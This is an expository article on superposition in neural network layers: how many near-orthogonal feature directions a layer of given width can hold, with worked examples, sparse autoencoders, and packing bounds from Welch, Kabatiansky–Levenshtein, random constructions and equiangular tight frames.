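# How many near-orthogonal features a neural network layer can hold

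## Features as directions, and why they overlap

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles than directions that are exactly at right angles. How many properties a layer can hold this way matters most to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Two figures for the same layer can differ without either being wrong, because they may rest on different assumptions about how many properties occur together and how the network reads them.

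### Activation vectors and feature directions

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then rewrites the list in turn. The list at each layer is called an activation vector, and the number of entries in it is the layer's width, d. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the puzzle that a layer has only thousands of dimensions, yet the network seems to represent millions of distinct concepts.

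"Concept" is loose, and the usual term is feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function that gives every text a number, whatever network happens to process the text. The feature "is in French" takes the value 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, while "has positive sentiment" might take any value in between. A network represents a feature as a direction if the feature's presence adds a fixed vector, the feature direction, to the activations in proportion to the feature's value. For m features with values z₁, …, zₘ and directions a₁, …, aₘ, the activation vector is then

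x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

For a question in French, the activations are the sum of the French direction, the question direction, and the directions for whatever else the sentence is about. Earlier layers may need complicated processing to detect that the sentence is French. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be a weighted sum.

The idea that networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) divides it into two claims, that activations break down into features that can be understood separately and that each feature corresponds to a direction. The paper's argument for the second claim is partly that directions are convenient for the network to use. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick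 out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

The evidence supports the linear representation hypothesis for some features and contradicts it for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects both kinds of evidence, including an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on games of Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99 per cent accuracy. The network did represent the board linearly, but it labelled pieces as mine or yours rather than black or white. Other features are not single directions: some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim, that every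 feature is a clean linear direction, "almost certainly false" for standard transformer language models. A count of directions therefore includes only the features that are linear directions, and leaves out features such as circular ones, which need a plane.

The simplest way to read a feature's value from the activations is to take their inner product with a fixed probe vector, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The probe vector can differ from the feature direction. In an illustration by Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, but each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction, so it returns its own feature's value perfectly. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that probes and directions also respond differently to a change of units. If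 one entry of every activation vector doubles, the matching entry of a feature direction doubles too, but the matching entry of a probe must halve to keep the reading the same.

### Why more than d directions must overlap

If a layer with d dimensions has more than d feature directions, at least one pair of them is not at right angles. To see why, suppose the non-zero vectors v₁, v₂, … are all at right angles to one another, and some weighted sum of them, c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, equals zero. The inner product of that sum with v₁ is c₁ times the squared length of v₁, because every other term vanishes, so c₁ must be zero. The same argument shows that every other weight is zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors.

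For two directions of unit length, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them. This is their overlap: 0 at right angles, 1 if they coincide, −1 if they point opposite ways. The largest absolute overlap in a set of directions is the set's coherence, μ. Overlap matters because of what a probe picks up along with its own feature. The reading of feature i with probe vector bᵢ is

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j.

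That last sum is the interference, the error that other active features cause. Levine gives an example with five directions spaced evenly around a plane, so that neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31. When two neighbouring features both have the value 1, reading the first along its own direction gives 1.31.

Better probes can reduce interference, but they cannot remove it for every feature when the number of features, m, exceeds the number of dimensions, d. To read all m features perfectly, the m-by-m table of inner products between probes and directions would need ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. That table has rank m, but inner products of vectors with d entries form a table of rank at most d. The cat-and-happy arrangement works because it has two features in two dimensions, and adding a third feature would make it impossible to read all of them without interference.

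### Superposition and sparsity

The superposition hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles, which causes some interference. The benefit outweighs the interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, and few image patches contain a dog's head. An inactive feature has the value zero and adds no interference, so only the features active on a given input interfere. Their number is the sparsity level k, and a smaller k means a sparser input.

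"Toy Models of Superposition" tested the idea by training small networks to compress 20 artificial feature values into five numbers and then reconstruct all 20. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the others, no matter how rarely the features were active. A network that ended with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, did the same when the features were always active. As the features became rarer, it represented more than five of them along overlapping directions, which formed regular patterns such as opposite pairs. Training can therefore produce superposition without anyone building it in, although the paper says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

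*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through an even smaller case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer can store the first feature and always guess 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can point the two features in opposite directions, so that the activation is z₁ − z₂, and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and are both read as 0. The expected squared error, summed over the two features, is then 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension cuts the error fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0002.

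A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with the axis of one neuron, and rotate both by 45° in the plane of those axes. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Superposition depends on the angles between the feature directions, regardless of how they line up with the neurons.

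### Three directions in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how overlapping directions work and how they fail. Let the directions be a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2) and a₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Each pair is 120° apart and has an overlap of −½. The feature values cannot be negative. Each feature's own direction serves as its probe vector, and a ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

| Feature values | Activation vector | Raw readings | Readings after the ReLU |
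|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the reading is exact for any positive value, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two features are equally active, both are read at half strength. This loss comes from the method of reading. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, one for each pair of features, so a procedure that first found the right wedge could solve for both values. This is a simple case of sparse recovery, in which a procedure searches for the few active features separately on each input.

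When all three features are equally active, however, their directions sum to zero. The activation vector is then the same as for an input with no features, so no method of reading the activations can tell the two inputs apart. More generally, adding the same amount to all three values never changes the activations, so the values 2, 1, 1 produce the same vector as 1, 0, 0.

### Finding the directions in a trained network

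Unlike in these examples, the directions in a trained language model are unknown. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and the columns of the SAE's output matrix are the learned directions (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Once researchers have a direction, they can check whether its feature is present or try to change the model's behaviour by adding the direction to its activations. Google DeepMind (2025) promotes its own collection of SAEs as a way to audit and debug AI systems.

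Levine questions whether an SAE recovers the features the network uses or imposes a convenient description of its own. One way to examine this question is to ask how many features the layer could hold.

### What "how many" can mean

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that appear in discussions of a layer's capacity. Most of the confusion comes from treating three separate questions as one.

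The number of directions that fit in a layer depends on its width d and the allowed overlap, not on the inputs or on what reads the features. In a plane, at most three directions fit if the absolute overlap between any two can be no more than ½. In high dimensions, the number grows exponentially with d for any fixed positive limit on overlap.

The number of feature values that can be recovered depends on the inputs and on the method used to recover them. The three directions in the plane can represent three features if only one is active at a time, but not if all three can be active at once. Garg and colleagues show that the method makes a large difference. When up to k features are active at once, fixed linear probes need a width that grows almost with the square of k, while sparse recovery needs one that grows roughly in proportion to k.

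An exponential count of directions does not by itself tell us how many features a network can compute with, because later layers have limited means of turning stored features into new ones. A next layer with 4,096 neurons starts from only 4,096 linear probes, one per neuron, so it cannot read a million features one by one, even if each of them is readable.

For a figure about directions, the width and the allowed overlap are enough. A figure for readable features means little unless it comes with four conditions:

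- the permitted error in a reading, ε, or an allowed overlap that implies one, together with the range of values the features take;
- the number of features active at once, k;
- the kind of readout, which may be linear (one fixed probe vector per feature and no further processing), linear with a threshold, or sparse recovery;
- whether the guarantee is worst-case, holding for every possible set of k active features, or typical-case, holding with high probability when the directions or the active features are random.

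The calculations that follow use a layer of width d = 4,096 with m = 1,000,000 candidate features, or about 244 per dimension. They assume that k = 20 features are active at once and permit an error of ε = 0.5. The width is realistic, since *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* works with activation vectors of this size from a mid-sized open model. The value of k is somewhat low. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs with about 100 latents active per token on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, though latents and features need not match one to one. If all the features were equally common, each would be active on one input in 50,000. Real latents vary much more in how often they are active, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines some that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

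The error of 0.5 suits features that are either present (1) or absent (0). As Garg and colleagues note, if every reading is off by less than 0.5, a cut-off at 0.5 correctly separates present features from absent ones. These numbers don't settle the last two conditions, and both make a large difference. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 active features from a million. A worst-case guarantee must cover every one of them, including those where all the interference adds up in the same direction, while a typical-case guarantee may leave out a small fraction.

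## Counting the directions that fit at a given overlap

Nobody knows the largest number of directions that fit into 4,096 dimensions if no two may overlap by more than 0.1. Mathematicians have solved packing problems of this kind exactly only in special cases. In general, they have an upper bound, which no set of directions can exceed, and a lower bound, which at least one set reaches. For nearly perpendicular directions in a wide layer, the two bounds differ by many orders of magnitude, and people often quote a lower bound as if it were an upper bound.

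### A ceiling from rank and trace

Let a₁, …, aₘ be unit-length directions in d dimensions, with m greater than d. Their inner products aᵢ·aⱼ form an m-by-m table with 1s on the diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, limits how small the overlaps can all be at once.

1. The diagonal entries add up to m. This sum is the table's trace, and it equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues.
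2. The table has rank at most d, so at most d of the eigenvalues differ from zero.
3. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d numbers with the sum m have the smallest sum of squares when each equals m/d. The squared entries therefore add up to at least d(m/d)² = m²/d.
4. The diagonal contributes m to that total. The squares of the other m(m−1) entries add up to at least m²/d − m = m(m−d)/d, so the average squared overlap is at least (m−d)/(d(m−1)).
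5. The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average, so μ ≥ √((m−d)/(d(m−1))).

Shi and colleagues give the same derivation and add that the total squared overlap is smallest exactly when the directions form a tight frame, a set that covers every direction of the space equally. A tight frame reaches the bound on μ itself only if every pair of directions also has the same absolute overlap. Such sets, called equiangular tight frames, are rarer.

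For a million directions at width 4,096, the bound is 0.0156, so any set of that size contains at least one pair that overlaps by that much or more.

Solving the inequality for m turns it into a ceiling on the count:

m ≤ d(1−μ²)/(1−dμ²), provided that μ is below 1/√d.

At width 4,096, 1/√d is 1/64, or 0.0156. With an allowed overlap of 0.01, at most 6,936 directions fit, 1.7 times the number of dimensions. As the allowed overlap approaches 1/64, the formula's denominator shrinks to zero, and at 1/64 and above the formula sets no limit.

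### Higher-order bounds and Alon's rank bound

Raising every entry of the table to a power s and repeating the argument gives a limit for overlaps above 1/√d. The diagonal entries remain 1, and the overlaps shrink from at most μ to at most μˢ. The rank can grow, but *Sets of unit vectors with small subset sums* (2012) quotes a lemma of the mathematician Noga Alon showing that it is at most N = C(d+s−1, s), the number of ways to choose s items from d kinds when repeats are allowed.

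The result is a family of higher-order Welch bounds, one for each s. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, state them as averages: over all m² ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, the mean of the overlap raised to the power 2s is at least 1/N. Removing the self-pairs gives a bound on the largest overlap,

μ²ˢ ≥ (m/N − 1)/(m − 1).

Setting s = 1 recovers the original bound. A higher order helps only when m exceeds N, which rises quickly with the order. At width 4,096 the second-order N is 8,390,656, so for a million directions 0.0156 remains the best bound of the family. At an overlap of exactly 1/√d, the original bound sets no limit on the number of directions, but the second-order bound limits it to (d+1)², or about 16.8 million at width 4,096.

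Alon's rank bound of 2003 comes from matching the power s to the number of directions. The argument needs one more fact, which *Equilateral sets in finite-dimensional normed spaces* derives from the same rank-and-trace inequality: a symmetric m-by-m table with ones on the diagonal and entries no larger than 1/√m elsewhere has rank at least m/2. Choose s so that μˢ is about 1/√m. The table of s-th powers then has rank at least m/2, yet its rank cannot exceed N. Comparing the two gives

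d ≥ c · ln m / (μ² ln(1/μ)),

for some fixed positive constant c and any μ between 1/√m and ½. Read as a ceiling, it allows at most exp(C·dμ² ln(1/μ)) directions, where C is another constant. Alon's bound also covers tables that are not symmetric. Garg and colleagues rely on this when they apply it to the inner products of probe vectors with feature directions.

These upper bounds hold at every width, but they are loose. For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, the tightest higher-order Welch bound, at s = 110, allows about 10²²⁰ directions.

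### The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound

Comparing areas on a sphere gives an upper limit on the number of directions, but the limit is too high to be useful. Each direction marks a point on the sphere, and a minimum angle between directions means each point can be surrounded by a cap that intersects no other cap. The number of directions therefore can't exceed the sphere's area divided by the area of one cap. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) calculates this limit for several widths. At width 768 and overlap 0.1, it is about 10¹³⁴. Even for directions at exact right angles, it is about 10¹¹⁶, while the true maximum is 768.

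Philippe Delsarte's linear programming method, from the 1970s, does much better. It uses a function f of the overlap, equal to 1 plus non-negative multiples of the Gegenbauer polynomials, a standard family whose sum over all ordered pairs from any set of directions, self-pairs included, is never negative. The sum of f(aᵢ·aⱼ) over all m² pairs is therefore at least m². If f is also zero or negative at every overlap allowed between distinct directions, only the m self-pairs can add anything positive, so the sum is at most m·f(1). It follows that m ≤ f(1). Every function that meets both conditions gives an upper limit on m, and the task is to find one with a small f(1). The original Welch bound corresponds to a multiple of t² − μ², where t is the overlap.

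Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein found a much better choice in 1978. Write S = √(1−μ²) and p = (1−S)/(2S). Their bound for a fixed positive overlap is

m ≤ exp(d·[(1+p) ln(1+p) − p ln p + o(1)]),

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero as d grows. When μ is small, the main part of the bracket is close to (μ²/2)(ln(2/μ) + ½). This is the same dependence on μ as in Alon's bound, with a known constant in front.

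The bound applies to spherical codes, which limit how closely two vectors may point the same way but let them point in opposite directions. If a set of vectors has a limit on absolute overlap, adding the opposite of every vector doubles its size and still gives a spherical code with the same limit. The upper bound for directions is therefore half the bound for spherical codes, and this factor of two does not change the exponential rate.

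The o(1) term matters more. Without it, the formula gives a limit of only about 15 directions at width 4,096 and overlap 1/64, even though the 4,096 coordinate axes fit. The formula describes how the limit grows with width, but it doesn't give the limit for a layer of a particular width.

### A floor from random directions

The usual proof that many directions fit uses coin tosses. Give each direction d entries, and set each entry to +1/√d or −1/√d at random. Every such vector has length 1. The inner product of two of them is the average of d independent numbers that are each +1 or −1, so it is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it strays:

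P(|aᵢ·aⱼ| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

There are m(m−1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one of them goes wrong is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, a step called the union bound, and that sum is at most m(m−1) exp(−dμ²/2). If it is below 1, then some outcome of the coin tosses has no bad pair, so a set with coherence μ or less exists. This works for any m up to

exp(dμ²/4).

With a tenth of that number, a single random draw succeeds with probability at least 99%. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) gives a similar exponential count for vectors drawn from a ball, using a formula that includes the desired probability of success.

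| Width d | Overlap 0.05 (87.1°) | Overlap 0.1 (84.3°) | Overlap 0.2 (78.5°) | Overlap at which the count reaches d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 2,165 | 0.186 |
| 4,096 | 13 | 28,001 | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.090 |
| 12,288 | 2,165 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10⁵³ | 0.055 |

The entries are values of exp(dμ²/4). Because the overlap μ is squared inside an exponential, small changes in it greatly change the count. At width 12,288, an overlap of 0.1 gives about 10¹³ directions, but an overlap of 0.05 gives 2,165, which is fewer than the 12,288 coordinate axes, which don't overlap at all. The random construction is therefore not useful where an entry is smaller than d.

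Choosing directions one at a time, and rejecting any candidate that overlaps too much with an earlier choice, guarantees a much larger set than a single draw, where one bad pair spoils the whole set. By Hoeffding's inequality, each accepted direction rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dμ²/2) of all possible sign patterns. Some pattern therefore remains available until the set has at least ½ exp(dμ²/2) members, which is half the square of the number in the table. This raises the guaranteed minimum from 28,001 to about 390 million at width 4,096 and overlap 0.1, and from 2,165 to 2.3 million at width 12,288 and overlap 0.05. The small number in the table is therefore due to the one-shot method, not a shortage of room.

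Even this lower bound can be far too low at modest widths. Luisto started from random directions and used numerical optimisation to push them apart, as if they repelled one another. At width 768, this produced 8,000 directions with a largest overlap of 0.082. Neither random argument guarantees even ten directions at that width and overlap.

### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states

Accounts of superposition often support the claim that exponentially many features fit in a layer by citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about compressing data. The lemma concerns distances between points. For any m points in a space of any dimension, any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and any whole number d greater than 8 ln(m)/ε², some linear map into d dimensions multiplies every squared distance between two of the points by a factor between 1−ε and 1+ε. The constant 8 depends on the proof,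 and Luisto lists published versions with 8, 16, 20 and 200.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives nearly perpendicular directions when applied to the origin and the unit vectors along the m coordinate axes of an m-dimensional space. The images of these vectors have lengths close to 1, and their overlaps are at most 2ε/(1−ε). The lemma therefore implies that the number of directions can grow exponentially with width.

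The numbers are poor, however, because the lemma promises more than the problem needs: it preserves the distances in any set of points whatever. With the constant 8, it guarantees two directions at width 4,096 and overlap 0.1, where the coin-toss argument gives 28,001. Luisto tried width 768 with ε = 1/6, aiming for an overlap of about a third, and got 13 directions. (Strictly, that ε ensures only 0.4.)

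The lemma also sets no upper limit on the number of directions. *Graph Embeddings via Tensor Products and Approximately Orthonormal Codes* (2022) nevertheless derives one from it, stating that at most a constant times exp(C·dε²) directions fit at overlap ε. The proof takes a number m that satisfies the lemma's condition, which shows that m directions fit but leaves open whether more would. The stated limit is wrong, because at ε = 1/√d it equals the same constant at every width d, while the d coordinate axes always fit.

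The lemma also does not show that a network can read the features it stores along such directions. Garg and colleagues call it only "suggestive" about how much superposition is possible.

### Three regimes

How the count grows with width depends on how the allowed overlap compares with 1/√d.

If the overlap μ is c/√d for a fixed c less than 1, the Welch bound limits the number of directions to about d/(1−c²), which grows only in proportion to d. When the overlap is half of 1/√d, there can be at most a third more directions than dimensions.

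At an overlap of c/√d, where c is a constant, the higher-order Welch bounds limit the number of directions to a fixed power of d. When d is large, N is close to dˢ/s!, so the bound of order s gives a ceiling once s! exceeds c²ˢ. For c = 1, the second order is enough, and the ceiling is of order d². For c = 2, the ninth order is needed, and the ceiling is of order d⁹. Some algebraic constructions reach order d² at an overlap of 1/√d. Random constructions don't help at an overlap of c/√d, because exp(dμ²/4) equals exp(c²/4), which doesn't grow with d.

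If the overlap μ is held fixed, at 0.1 for example, the count grows exponentially with the width d. The exponent is at least dμ²/2, by the one-at-a-time construction, and at most a constant times dμ² ln(1/μ), by Alon's bound. When people say that a layer has room for exponentially many features, they have a fixed overlap in mind.

The regimes describe a series of ever wider layers, so a single layer does not fall clearly into one of them. For example, an overlap of 0.1 at width 4,096 is both a fixed number and 6.4 times 1/√d. To assess a single layer, it is better to put its width and overlap into the bounds that hold at every width.

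### How far apart the bounds remain

For a fixed overlap, the best lower and upper bounds on the number of directions that fit in d dimensions both have the form exp(rate × d), with different rates. Salmon (2026) computes both rates in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*.

| Overlap | Floor | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein ceiling (1978) | Best ceiling (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
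| 0.1 | 0.005025 | 0.017595 | 0.017589 |
| 0.25 | 0.032269 | 0.083936 | 0.083708 |
| 0.5 | 0.143841 | 0.277913 | 0.274903 |

At overlap μ = 0.1, the upper bound's exponential growth rate is 3.5 times the lower bound's. Every additional 1,000 dimensions multiplies the lower bound by about 150 and the upper bound by about 44 million. The ratio between the two rates grows roughly as ln(1/μ) as μ shrinks and the directions come closer to perpendicular.

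The exponential rate in the lower bound comes from the one-at-a-time construction, which goes back to Claude Shannon and others. Recent work has not changed that rate, but Gil Fernández, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, improve the factor in front of the exponential. They model a random packing as a gas of hard spheres and estimate how crowded it is around a typical sphere. At overlap 0.1 their factor is about d/21, or 195 at width 4,096, although the theorem is about spherical codes in the limit of large d. Most of that gain came from an earlier paper by Jenssen, Joos and Perkins, which had already given a factor proportional to d.

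*The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) reports that recent work lowered the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein upper bound by a constant factor, but only for angles below about 63°, so the improvement does not apply to nearly perpendicular directions.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* lowered the rate itself, proving upper bounds for spherical codes that are exponentially better than the 1978 ones at every angle. OpenAI reports that an internal version of its Astra model generated the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalised them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, explains the idea for binary codes, the related problem of choosing strings of zeros and ones that differ in many places.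 The older proof attaches a line to each codeword and counts how many such lines can coexist, while the new one attaches a subspace of exponentially large dimension. Omar Alrabiah and Venkatesan Guruswami independently reached the same bound for binary codes at the same time, using quantum channels. Barg calls the improvement "small but conceptually important".

The change in the rate is very small for near-orthogonal directions. At overlap 0.1 and width 4,096, it lowers the ceiling's exponential term by about 2.5 per cent. At overlap 0.5 and the same width, it lowers the term by a factor of about 200,000, but directions with that overlap are only 60° apart.

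In October 2026, Salmon gave the exact rate that Delsarte's method can reach, using OpenAI and Anthropic models for parts of the argument. At overlap 0.1, OpenAI's bound already matches that rate to eight decimal places. Delsarte's method can therefore barely improve the bound at this overlap, and closing the gap would take either a different kind of proof or much better sets of directions.

### A million directions at width 4,096

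In the running case, which has a million directions, the largest overlap must be at least 0.0156 by the Welch bound. A million directions drawn at random have a largest overlap of about 0.11, seven times the bound.

The value of 0.11 comes from the number of pairs. The overlap of two random directions follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.0156. A million directions form about 500 billion pairs, and the most extreme of that many draws typically lies about seven standard deviations out, at 0.11. The coin-toss formula guarantees a set in which no overlap exceeds 0.116, and choosing directions one at a time lowers that guaranteed limit to 0.084. The smallest achievable maximum overlap lies between 0.0156 and 0.084, and purpose-built sets can narrow that range.

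The Welch bound nearly equals the standard deviation of the random overlaps because Welch's argument sets a minimum for the average squared overlap, and random directions already come within half a per cent of that minimum. A better arrangement of a million unit-length directions therefore can't noticeably reduce the total squared overlap. It can only spread the overlap more evenly, so that no pair has an unusually large share.

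So a set of directions can be nearly orthogonal on average and still contain many pairs that overlap too much. Among the million random directions, 99.86 per cent of pairs overlap by less than 0.05. The remaining pairs number almost 700 million, and each direction overlaps by more than 0.05 with about 1,400 others. How much these pairs matter depends on how many features are active at once.

### Checking a claim about a 12,288-dimensional model

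GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has activation vectors with 12,288 entries. Popular explanations often say that a model this wide has room for billions of almost perpendicular concepts. This may well be true of directions, but the claim is easy to misread.

"Almost perpendicular" does not specify an angle. In the last row of the table of random counts, the number of directions rises from 2,165 to more than 10⁵³ as the smallest permitted angle falls from 87.1° to 78.5°, and a reader might call any of those angles almost perpendicular. To guarantee a billion directions, the coin-toss construction must allow overlaps of up to 0.082, which keeps any two directions at least 85.3° apart. Choosing the directions one at a time raises that minimum angle to 86.6°. If "almost perpendicular" means at least 89°, each construction guarantees fewer than five directions, while the eighth-order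 Welch bound allows about 3 × 10²⁹, so these calculations don't settle whether a billion fit.

The coin-toss argument's figure of about 2 × 10¹³ directions at an overlap of 0.1 is a lower bound on what GPT-3 could hold, and a second misreading treats it as the maximum. At the same overlap, the one-at-a-time argument gives a lower bound of more than 10²⁶. Showing that a model has run out of room requires an upper bound, and the upper bounds at this width and overlap are far higher still.

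Every pair must meet the angle limit, so judging a set by its typical pair is also a mistake. Among a billion random directions in 12,288 dimensions, about 95 per cent of pairs lie between 89° and 91°, but the worst pair is only about 85.5° apart. The set therefore does not fit within one degree of perpendicular, even though a plot of its angles would seem to show that it does. Luisto describes a similar problem with an experiment in a video by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, which adjusted a set of vectors to reduce their average overlap. The average overlap became small, but the set had strong outliers.

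Random directions are also an uncertain model of a trained network. Luisto measured the vectors that GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, assigns to its input tokens, and found an average overlap of 0.27 at width 768. The overlap between random directions at that width would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Token vectors are not feature directions, since each may combine many features, so this measurement can't be used to count features. But it shows that training can produce vectors with far more overlap than the geometry requires.

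## Arrangements with the least possible overlap

A few sets of directions reach the Welch bound exactly. No set of a million directions at width 4,096 does, although one known construction comes within about 0.2 per cent of it. Small networks trained on artificial data spread their features evenly only in a weaker sense, and correlations between features disrupt this evenness.

### Tight frames and equiangular tight frames

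In a tight frame of m unit-length directions a₁, …, aₘ in d dimensions, the sum (a₁·x)² + … + (aₘ·x)² is the same for every vector x of length 1. Adding this sum over d perpendicular choices of x gives the total squared length of the directions, which is m, so the sum for each x is m/d. In matrix form, a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₘaₘᵀ equals m/d times the identity.

Equiangular tight frames are the only sets that reach the Welch bound, as its derivation shows. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact when the table of inner products has d non-zero eigenvalues, all equal to m/d. That table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix above, so the sets that meet this condition are exactly the tight frames. The last step, from the average squared overlap to the largest, is exact only if every pair has the same absolute overlap.

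The three directions at 120° in a plane, for example, overlap by ½ in absolute value, which equals the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions. More generally, d+1 directions that point to the corners of a regular simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron, overlap by −1/d and reach the bound.

Five directions spaced evenly around a plane form a tight frame but not an equiangular one. Shi and colleagues calculate that their squared overlaps add up to 7.5, counting each pair twice, which is the least possible for five directions in two dimensions. But neighbours overlap by 0.31 and the other pairs by −0.81, so the coherence is 0.81, well above the Welch bound of 0.61.

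### How many lines can be equiangular

A direction and its opposite have the same absolute overlap with any other direction, so mathematicians count lines through the origin. A set of lines is equiangular if every pair meets at the same angle. Jiang, Tidor and colleagues (2019), in *Equiangular lines with a fixed angle*, credit Gerzon with the general upper limit of d(d+1)/2 equiangular lines in d dimensions, which is proved by representing each direction as a matrix.

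1. Replace each unit vector aᵢ by the d-by-d matrix Pᵢ = aᵢaᵢᵀ, which is symmetric.
2. Multiply two of these matrices entry by entry and add up the results. The total is (aᵢ·aⱼ)², which is 1 if i = j and μ² otherwise.
3. Suppose that c₁P₁ + … + cₘPₘ = 0. Taking the same product with Pⱼ gives (1−μ²)cⱼ + μ²(c₁ + … + cₘ) = 0. The second term is the same for every j, so all the weights equal some number c. Then c(1 − μ² + mμ²) = 0, so c is zero.
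4. The m matrices are therefore linearly independent. The symmetric d-by-d matrices form a space of dimension d(d+1)/2, so m cannot be larger than that.

At width 4,096, Gerzon's limit is 8,390,656 lines. The true maximum is usually much lower in the dimensions where it is known. In *Real equiangular lines in dimensions 18–20 and sharp fixed-angle bounds*, Djaljapayan, Liao and Yu (2026) worked with OpenAI's GPT-6 to settle the last open cases up to dimension 41. They proved maxima of 57, 72 and 90 lines in dimensions 18, 19 and 20, where Gerzon's limit is 171, 190 and 210. From dimension 24 to 41, the maximum stays at 276 while the limit rises from 300 to 861.

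The limit has the right order of growth in high dimensions. De Caen's construction gives at least 2(d+1)²/9 lines whenever d has the form 6·4ⁱ − 1, so at least 524,288 lines fit in 1,535 dimensions.

Equiangular lines that also form a tight frame are rarer. As Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 1/μ must be an odd whole number unless m is d+1 or 2d. When m is more than 2d, this follows from the table of inner products. Replacing its diagonal with zeros and dividing by μ gives a table of zeros, ones and minus ones. Because the original table had rank d, the new one has the eigenvalue −1/μ at least m−d times. An irrational eigenvalue of a whole-number table always comes with at least one other that occurs equally often, which is impossible here because −1/μ already accounts for more than half of the eigenvalues. So 1/μ is a whole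 number, and a parity argument shows that it is odd.

For a million directions at width 4,096, the Welch bound gives 1/μ = 64.13, which is not an odd integer, so no equiangular tight frame of that size exists. Solving the Welch formula for m gives m = d + d(d−1)/(1/μ² − d), and at d = 4,096 no odd value of 1/μ makes m a whole number. The only candidates above 4,096 directions are therefore the two exceptional sizes, 4,097 and 8,192.

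Allowing two overlap values instead of one removes the obstacle. Suppose the 4,096 entries of a vector are labeled with the strings of 12 bits. Each entry is 1/64 or −1/64, and a quadratic polynomial in the bits determines its sign. Two such vectors are at right angles if their polynomials differ only in the linear terms. They overlap by exactly 1/64, up to sign, if the difference between their quadratic parts has full rank. Codes that Anthony Kerdock published in 1972 supply 2,048 quadratic parts, and the difference between any two of them has full rank. Each part allows 4,096 choices of linear terms. Adding the coordinate axes brings the total to 8,392,704 directions with a coherence of 1/64, or 0.015625.

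Any million of these directions can be used in the running example, where the Welch bound is 0.015593. The least possible coherence is therefore known almost exactly, whereas with general-purpose constructions it could only be placed between 0.0156 and 0.084.

### Fixing the overlap

In all known families of equiangular lines whose size grows as d², the angle between the lines approaches 90° as d grows. If the overlap is instead fixed at α, the number of lines grows only in proportion to d.

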